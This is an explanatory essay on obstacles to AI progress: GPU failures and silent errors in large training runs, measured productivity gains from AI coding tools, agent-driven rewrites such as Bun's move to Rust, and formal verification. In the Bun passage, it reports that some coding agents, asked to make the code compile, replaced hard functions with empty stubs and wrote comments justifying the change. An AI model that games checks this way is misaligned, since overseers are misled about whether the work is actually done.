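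Meta's old method was no longer practical at 100,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes in every 18 for training. Based on the failure rate of their 32,000-GPU run, they would have expected a failure only every 50 minutes at this scale. The T/n rule is reliable only if T stays the same, and a new or larger cluster may have a much lower T.

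Their solution was to divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training on slightly less text per step. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3. They measured the delay on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's quality on only 256, so there is weaker evidence that the method doesn't harm large models.

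### Errors that raise no alarm

A GPU that stops is fairly easy to notice, but one that keeps running and returns wrong numbers can do more damage because the other GPUs use its results. Suppose 1,000 GPUs each calculate a slope for the same weight. The correct value is 0.1, but one GPU returns 1 million. The average is about 1,000, so every copy of the model receives a slope 10,000 times too large. Developers usually cap the size of an update, which limits the damage from a huge error like this but not from small ones.

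Engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that it happened every week or two during Gemini training. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 stops caused by bad numbers to seven machines. The investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

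A faulty GPU may give a wrong answer only occasionally, or only for certain calculations, so it can pass an ordinary test. Wan and colleagues found that the chipmaker's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such faults. As a last resort, they rerun part of the training on small groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, they first test six groups of four consecutive machines. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, they form new groups by taking every sixth machine. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, they remove machine 13, the only one in both failed groups.

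Software can cause silent errors too. While training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025, OpenAI found a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use. According to ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, the bug was rare but recurred throughout the run, even though OpenAI had done several large test runs beforehand. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that isolating the bug took extensive debugging.

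In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, Dwarkesh repeats hearsay that a rounding bug slowed the original training of GPT-4. The arithmetic behind the story is sound. One common 16-bit format cannot represent 2,049, so if a program keeps a running total in this format and adds 1 to it 10,000 times, the total gets stuck at 2,048. Training adds up very many small gradients, so such rounding could discard most of them.

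Neural networks tolerate small errors, which makes these faults harder to find. An error in a payroll program gives somebody the wrong pay, and that person complains, but a small arithmetic error in a training program may only make the model a little worse, and nobody knows how good it should have been. The published counts include only the errors that engineers found, so the total harm is unknown.

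### Faults after training

A model's answers can also get worse after training without any change to its weights. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving poorer answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic found three faults. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the third made the system choose worse responses too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the first fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

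The first fault began on 5 August and Anthropic fixed it on 4 September, according to the status report that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. Users at first mistook the poor answers for the model's normal variation. Anthropic also ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two people could send the same request and have different problems.

In 2026, Anthropic similarly traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three unrelated changes in the software around the model, none of which affected the model's weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so their reports did not match. Such faults probably do little to delay more capable models, except where laboratories use the affected tools in their own research.

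### A bottleneck or a tax?

A run that does useful work 80 per cent of the time needs 1.25 times as much computing power to finish by the same date. The equivalent delay is the time developers normally take to increase their computing power by that factor. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year and the useful share of time is u, the delay in years is log(1/u) / log(g).

Ho and colleagues found that training computation grew a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, or about 4.6 times a year. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development gives a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts this spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a rise of 80 per cent. That probably understates the growth in computing power, because a dollar buys more of it each year.

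| Useful time | Delay if computing power grows 4.6 times a year | Delay if it grows 1.8 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| 80% | 2 months | 5 months |
| 44% | 6 months | 17 months |

These delays do not add up from year to year. If every run loses 10 per cent of its time, each new level of computing power arrives about a month late at the faster rate, but the growth rate stays the same.

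Engineering failures become a bottleneck if the losses they cause grow with the cluster until extra GPUs add no useful work. With a 10-minute restart and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, useful work peaks at 150,000 GPUs and then falls, because the stoppages caused by each additional GPU lose more work than it adds. At the higher failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues reported, the peak comes at 90,000 GPUs, so Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster was already slightly too large for the old software. Reducing the restart to 3 minutes at that same failure rate moves the peak to 300,000.

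Epoch AI argues that failures will not limit the size of training runs in practice. If GPUs store checkpoints in one another's memory instead of on disks, a save takes about a third of a second, and a run would need about 560 million GPUs before failures came as fast as checkpoints could be saved. But this calculation assumes a constant failure rate per GPU and leaves out restart time, which was Meta's main problem.

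Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *SPARe* about clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, where they think restarts can take up most of the time. They propose giving the same work to several groups of GPUs so that training can continue when one fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40 to 50 per cent compared with ordinary duplication, but it required two to three times as much computation as a run without failures. Developers who increase their computing power 4.6 times a year would make up the difference in five to nine months.

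So far, failures have slowed large training runs but not stopped them, and only because engineers kept rewriting the software as clusters grew. OpenAI had to do this too. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. This supports the premise that AI needs software as well as hardware. It lends less support to the idea that slow programmers will hold AI back, because the amount of new code can be small. The main parts of ByteDance's system come to about 40,000 lines, not counting the existing software it builds on.

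### Who can pay the tax

Epoch AI expects the cost of training a leading model to exceed $1 billion by 2027. Losing 3 per cent of a $1 billion run would waste $30 million, and losing 20 per cent would waste $200 million. A company spending this much can easily justify a team of specialists to reduce the loss.

Smaller developers have fewer failures because they use fewer GPUs. If each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, a run on 504 GPUs should stop only about every four days. But smaller developers also have fewer people to deal with problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on new Nvidia hardware that some of the necessary software did not yet support. When its developers went from 16 machines to 60, processing speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second until they retuned the system. The *Salamandra Technical Report*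 (2025) describes the training of a family of smaller models on a new cluster, where the developers had to resubmit the job by hand after each error.

The skill needed for large training runs does spread. Meta and ByteDance have published their methods, and Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5 enabled it to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. But the largest runs still depend on experience that only a few organisations have. This limits the number of independent attempts at human-level AI, though only one needs to succeed.

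## How much more software do people ship with AI coding tools?

AI coding tools are the most direct test of the fourth premise, that no tool will soon make programmers much more productive. Researchers have studied these tools in randomised trials and by following developers and firms that adopted them. The larger studies all show that people now write much more code, but that the amount of finished software has grown far less.

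### METR's 2025 trial

In early 2025 the evaluation group METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, but the developers believed it had shortened the tasks by about 20 per cent. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent for the slowdown.

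The trial is good evidence that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them. It is weaker evidence of how much the tools help, because it covered only 16 people, who used early-2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on projects they already knew well.

### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speed-up of 6 per cent, and between 5 and 25 per cent depending on the tasks and developers.

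METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

Researchers can miss most of the benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand, and that AI cuts five of them to 2 hours and makes no difference to the rest. The total falls from 200 hours to 110, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer keeps four of the five easy tasks out of the trial, the researchers see a fall from 120 hours to 102, a saving of only 15 per cent.

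Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These answers can both be right, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken three days by hand and wasn't worth that much time. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt both figures, though.

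### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit and, when the work is ready, opens a pull request asking other people to review the changes and merge them into the project. The project's developers periodically package the code as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

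The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents edit and run code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents take a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and submit a pull request.

Demirer and colleagues compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They chose developers from the earlier year because those in the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows how much output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

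| Output | All three generations combined | Interactive agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | +741% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | +187% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | +109% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times | +26% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | +20% |

The combined figures are sums of separate estimates. For lines of code, autocomplete added 228 per cent, interactive agents 741 per cent and autonomous agents 658 per cent, for a total increase of 1,627 per cent, or 17.3 times the original output. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers started writing 17.3 times as much code.

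The figures also weight all developers equally, regardless of how many commits they make. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but together they produce only 11 per cent more. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent in the most active quarter, so total output grew by less than the figures in the table.

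People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23 per cent more commits in the long run, so timing could explain part of the 109 per cent increase for interactive agents, but not most of it.

Releases are the closest measure here to finished software, but the estimate excludes most developers, because they had made no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. The effect also varies by tool, with Claude Code raising releases by 29 per cent while GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex had no detectable effect. Counting releases can also miss gains, since a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one without publishing more often.

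App store data give a rough check on whether the extra software found users. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether this was because many of the extra apps were poor or because users had no more time than before to try new ones.

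### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as combining the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which makes them strong complements, like buses and drivers.

Suppose finished software needs two equally weighted inputs, code and review. If the amount of code grows by a factor of A and the amount of review stays the same, output grows by a factor of

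(½ × A^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3. As A grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero, which leaves (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent.

| Growth in code | Growth in output, elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
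| 10 times | 1.26 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 2 times | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code already brings most of the possible gain.

The actual estimate is based on autocomplete alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code. The estimate gives the previous stage's output a weight of three-quarters instead of a half. At that weight, unlimited lines of code would raise the next stage's output by 59 per cent, but the gain would shrink at each later stage, and releases would rise by only about 9 per cent. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, probably because they also help with later stages, such as by summarising changes for reviewers.

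The 26 per cent limit assumes that developers do not use the time they save to do more review. If they used to spend half their time writing code and moved all of that time to review, the amount of review would double, and output would be 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5 times what it was. The GitHub figures already include any shift of this kind, and releases still rose by much less than that. Some of the saved time may have gone into code that nobody released, or into work outside GitHub.

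### Finished work at 718 firms

Open-source developers often choose their own projects, so they may not be typical of employed programmers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams, from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes over the same months at firms that adopted them later or not at all.

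After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Earlier AI assistants had raised lines of code by 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm, including people who did not use the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a program for tracking work. A task normally counts as complete once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent. The counts would be misleading if teams had taken on bigger tasks, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer.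 They found no sign that tasks had grown.

They traced the missing gain to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Each revised change has to be reviewed again, which leaves less time to review others. Suppose a team can do 60 reviews a week. If one change in five needs a second review, the team can finish 50 changes. If half of them do, it can finish only 40, however fast its members write code.

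Firms could move people from writing code to reviewing it. This may take longer than the study lasted, because the best reviewers usually know the code well, and a firm cannot quickly hire more people who do.

### Brooks's accidental share

These results allow a rough estimate of f, the share of programming work that Brooks called accidental. Removing all of that work would multiply productivity by 1/(1 − f). If a tool only makes it s times as fast, the gain is

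1/(1 − f + f/s)

Suppose that writing code is the accidental part of software work, and that AI has made it 17.3 times as fast while total output has grown to 1.3 times its earlier level. Then f, the accidental share of the work before AI, is about 0.24. Brooks guessed that it was half or less.

The estimate is only an illustration, mainly because AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same job, so writing 17.3 times as many lines doesn't mean writing the same program 17.3 times as fast. Using commits instead, which rose 2.8 times, gives a share of 36 per cent. With the figures for interactive agents alone, the share is about 19 per cent. Agents also make some design decisions, which Brooks would have called essential work, and the number of releases is a crude measure of output.

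### Are the studies already out of date?

Both large studies' data on programmers' work end in March 2026, and the tools have improved since. They were already improving while Demirer and colleagues were collecting data. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were also getting harder to measure.

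METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how much a better model can help. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task that suits AI well, because success can be measured by timing the script. Nobody worked without AI, so the result does not show how much either model helped overall.

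The strongest case for a large gain comes from the AI laboratory Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a researcher there was probably more than twice as productive. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code. In the simplest version of his model, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output.

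Kwa also argues that code and other research work cannot be very strong complements. If researchers needed the two in fixed proportion, even a perfect coding tool would only free the half of their time they had spent on code, which would let them double their output of both. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. He puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 or more. This does not directly contradict the estimate of 0.25, because Kwa lets people move their time between tasks, while Demirer and colleagues hold human effort fixed.

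The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. Kwa acknowledges that researchers may write code because it is fun, or write a lot of code that is barely useful. AI code may also be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for this brings Kwa's estimate down to about two. Other people at METR disagree with his conclusion.

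The same square-root rule greatly overestimates output on GitHub. For 17.3 times as much code, it predicts 4.2 times as much output, but releases rose only by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic's researchers may get more from their code than the average GitHub developer, since they can test an idea without publishing anything. But Kwa infers their output from the amount of code, and that inference failed in both large studies.

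Better evidence exists, but most of it is private. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI can also review code. If it did so reliably, review capacity would grow along with the supply of code, and the 26 per cent limit would no longer apply. Each generation of tools has already taken on later steps in development. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent, because they create pull requests themselves. People would still have to decide what to build and check that the AI reviewer was catching the mistakes that mattered. These studies also don't cover the agents that have since rewritten whole programs.

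### Has the historical trend broken?

The amount of code people write has clearly risen above its earlier trend. Before AI tools, programmers' measured productivity grew by at most 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the 30 per cent rise in lines of code at Chen and Stratton's firms would have taken almost nine years. Across the whole of GitHub, the number of pull requests that developers merged each month followed a roughly straight line from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above it from early 2025.

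Open-source developers who use the best agents have probably broken the old trend in finished software, but nobody has shown that firms have. Chen and Stratton's results do not rule out a break in firms. Their data allow a gain of up to 12 per cent, which would equal nearly four years of growth at the old rate.

A tool that raises output by 30 per cent once would do little to support hardware-driven forecasts, because it leaves the later growth rate unchanged. Processor performance rose by about 23 per cent a year between 2000 and 2022. To match that rate, programmers would need another 30 per cent gain in finished software about every 15 months. The jump in commits after Opus 4.5 suggests that better models can keep increasing the amount of code, but no study has tracked software releases for long enough to show whether they keep rising too.

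## Can AI agents build and rebuild large systems?

Engineers have usually avoided rewriting large programs, because the work took months or years and gave users nothing new in the meantime. In 2026 several teams gave this work to coding agents.

### Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must specify when to release each piece of memory. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to release memory, or released the same piece twice, so Bun leaked memory or crashed. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

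In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig by hand. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in the result.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data. Sumner tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest.

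At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the code changes, not the writer's reasoning. The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through those before turning to the failing tests.

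Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions. Early on, some of them ran commands that interfered with the others' work. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones and added long comments justifying the change. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He also read much of the code himself, alongside the original.

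Bun's tests did not depend on Zig, so they also worked on the new version. The new version passed every test on all six platforms, including about 1.4 million checks on Linux, and the agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

The tests still missed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which Bun's developers later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an assertion normally just checks that something is true, but one of Bun's also added a file to a list. Zig ran it in every version of the program, but Rust leaves this kind of assertion out of the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list, and a feature for web developers broke.

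Sumner counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609.

Releasing the new version took much longer than writing it. Claude Code began using it in June, but the first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the new code. According to the Bun team's *Bun 1.4* (2026), this release also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features, so the rewrite was not the only cause of the delay. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains that Sumner had promised the release for 7 July and then repeatedly missed new dates. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, which suggests that Bun's agents were proposing changes faster than anyone could review and merge them.

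### GitHub's rewrite, one component at a time

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot, from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). GitHub wanted other programs to be able to run Copilot inside themselves without a separate JavaScript engine.

Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old parts to the new. Toub accepted this extra work and replaced one component at a time. Users received each new component while most of the old program was still running, which made faults easier to trace. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*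 (2026) reports that GitHub published 135 releases in that time.

Toub said the work took about $120,000 of AI model usage and three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. Like Sumner's figure, his estimate is an experienced engineer's guess about work that nobody did by hand.

Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects it to other programming languages, although GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". He also notes that no human read all of the new code. At 400 lines an hour, reading it would have taken one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The team therefore had to rely heavily on automated tests.

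### The old program as a specification

Years before both rewrites, people had decided most of what the programs must do, which Brooks called the essential work. The agents mainly had the accidental work of expressing those decisions in new code. An agent unsure how Bun should handle a damaged file could check what the old version did.

The same tool can look far more powerful on a rewrite than on a new program when more of the rewrite is accidental work. Suppose agents make accidental work 50 times as fast and leave essential work unchanged. A rewrite that is 95 per cent accidental work would then go about 14 times as fast, while a new program that is half accidental work would go only about twice as fast.

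Other successful projects also had an existing system or test suite to check the new code against. Willison (2026) quotes an account of moving part of the Ladybird browser to Rust, which took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines. The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) describes Bun's new type checker, which finds certain mistakes in TypeScript programs. It is a port of an existing checker and passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. According to a later post by Willison (2026), Amazon used a swarm of agents to write an imitation of its cloud services for testing. The agents made 29,684 commits in three weeks and could compare their imitation with the real services.

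The agents still had to do some essential work. The Zig code did not specify how long Bun needed each piece of data, so they had to infer it from how the program behaved. They also had to divide Bun into about 100 parts and untangle the ones that depended on one another.

An old program can also be an incomplete guide to what its replacement must do. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), the programmer Addy Osmani warns that other teams may depend on behaviour that nobody recorded in the code. Suppose a payroll program happens to list employees alphabetically, and a bank's software relies on that order. A rewrite that lists them by employee number could pass every payroll test and still cause the bank to pay the wrong people.

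Tests can leave even more out. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They used public tests of coding agents to guide improvements to the Python version. Python usually needs fewer lines than Rust, but a version that does well on those tests could still lack features the tests never use.

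### Starting without any code

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. After two weeks and about $20,000 of model use, they had 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux operating system. But the programs the compiler produced ran slowly, and towards the end new fixes often broke things that had worked.

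The agents had no old code to translate, but the goal was already clear. C has a published standard, large collections of tests, and a mature compiler, GCC. When every agent got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest, so that agents working on different files could find different bugs.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal product that Codex built from an empty repository. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and three engineers had overseen roughly 1,500 pull requests. OpenAI estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. The engineers decided what the product should do as they went along, and at first they spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' poor code. This is good evidence that agents can write a large new system under close direction,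 but weaker evidence about the system's quality, because OpenAI sells Codex and outsiders cannot inspect the product.

Microsoft has published more informative figures on everyday work. Over ten months from May 2025, its developers used GitHub's coding agent for tasks in the main code of .NET, software that many other programs run on. Of the pull requests they decided on, they accepted 67.9 per cent of the agent's and 87.1 per cent of those from Microsoft staff. The agent and the staff probably had different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of their relative ability.

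According to daily.dev's summary, the agent succeeded on 84.7 per cent of tasks that involved removing or tidying code, but it struggled with decisions about how the parts of the system should fit together. It did worst at making code faster, with 54.5 per cent, even though speed is easy to measure, so a clear goal does not always make a task easy for an agent. The agent's success rate rose from 41.7 per cent to about 71 per cent after the developers wrote proper setup instructions, so some of its early failures may have been due to missing information.

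These tests began with models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But Engineer's Codex gives a reason new products may stay harder than rewrites, even for strong models. As Brooks observed, people often discover what they want only by trying a version, so no test can show in advance whether the product is right.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

Brooks thought formal verification took too much work for most software, and the best-known later example supports him. In 2009 a team in Australia finished formally verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, verifying the new version of Bun, which has about 780,000 lines, would take about 1,800 person-years.

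Even an unreliable model can be useful for this work, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing a valid proof, 60 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had written a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

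Researchers have applied the same approach to ordinary programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they met these specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Most of these programs were small. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI had translated a larger program, the widely used compression library zlib, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

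That property leaves out most of what people want from a compression program. A program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it, because "decompressing" the file gives back the original. No program can shrink every file and still recover each original, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Somebody therefore has to decide which files matter and how much smaller they should become.

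In a rewrite, engineers could avoid this problem by proving that the new program behaves exactly like the old one. But Sumner rewrote Bun partly to get rid of bugs, and an exact copy would have kept them. He would have needed a specification that separated the behaviour users relied on from the behaviour they complained about.

AI can also help write specifications. In *Verina*, a 2025 test of fairly simple programming tasks, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification about half the time. Newer models are probably better, but if proofs became easy to produce, the remaining mistakes in specifications would matter more because there would be fewer mistakes of other kinds.

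### How much of AI does AI build?

AI matters most to timelines if it speeds up the development of better AI. Both large rewrites were small examples of this. Copilot helped rebuild the software that runs Copilot, and Claude rewrote the program that runs Claude Code. The measured benefit to Claude Code was small, with its typical startup time on Linux falling from 517 to 464 milliseconds.

AI laboratories often report how much of their code AI writes. *How Codex is built* (2026) gives the Codex team's estimate that Codex wrote more than 90 per cent of its own app, and reports a similar figure for Claude Code. A typical engineer on the team runs four to eight agents at once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at more than a quarter in October 2024 and three-quarters in April 2026.

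These shares are high, but they don't measure speed. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI takes over 90 per cent of that work without taking any of their time. They still have 55 per cent of their old work to do, so they become at most 1.8 times as productive. Counting lines can also exaggerate AI's contribution. In Microsoft's .NET project, 65.7 per cent of the lines the agent added were tests.

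Most of this code is also separate from the AI model. An app such as Codex sends requests to a model, runs the model's commands and shows the results. A better app makes the model more useful but does not change its weights. Researchers need better training methods, data or computing power to produce a better model.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs and keeps the best ones, had made one calculation used to train the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The calculation therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent. AlphaEvolve could make this gain because a program can time each version of the calculation and check its answers.

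Estimates of the overall effect on research are larger, but they are based mostly on researchers' own impressions. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported on average that Claude made them 50 per cent more productive. In April 2026 the company reported that staff put the gain from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about fourfold. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports like these need outside checks. Anthropic judged that a fourfold gain in individual productivity would not double the pace of its research.

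One reason is that experiments take time to run. If a researcher spends a day coding an experiment that runs for nine days, an agent that writes the code instantly shortens the work only from ten days to nine. If the experiment runs for an hour, the same agent can save nearly all of the time. AI should therefore speed up research most where small experiments give reliable results, and least where researchers have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.
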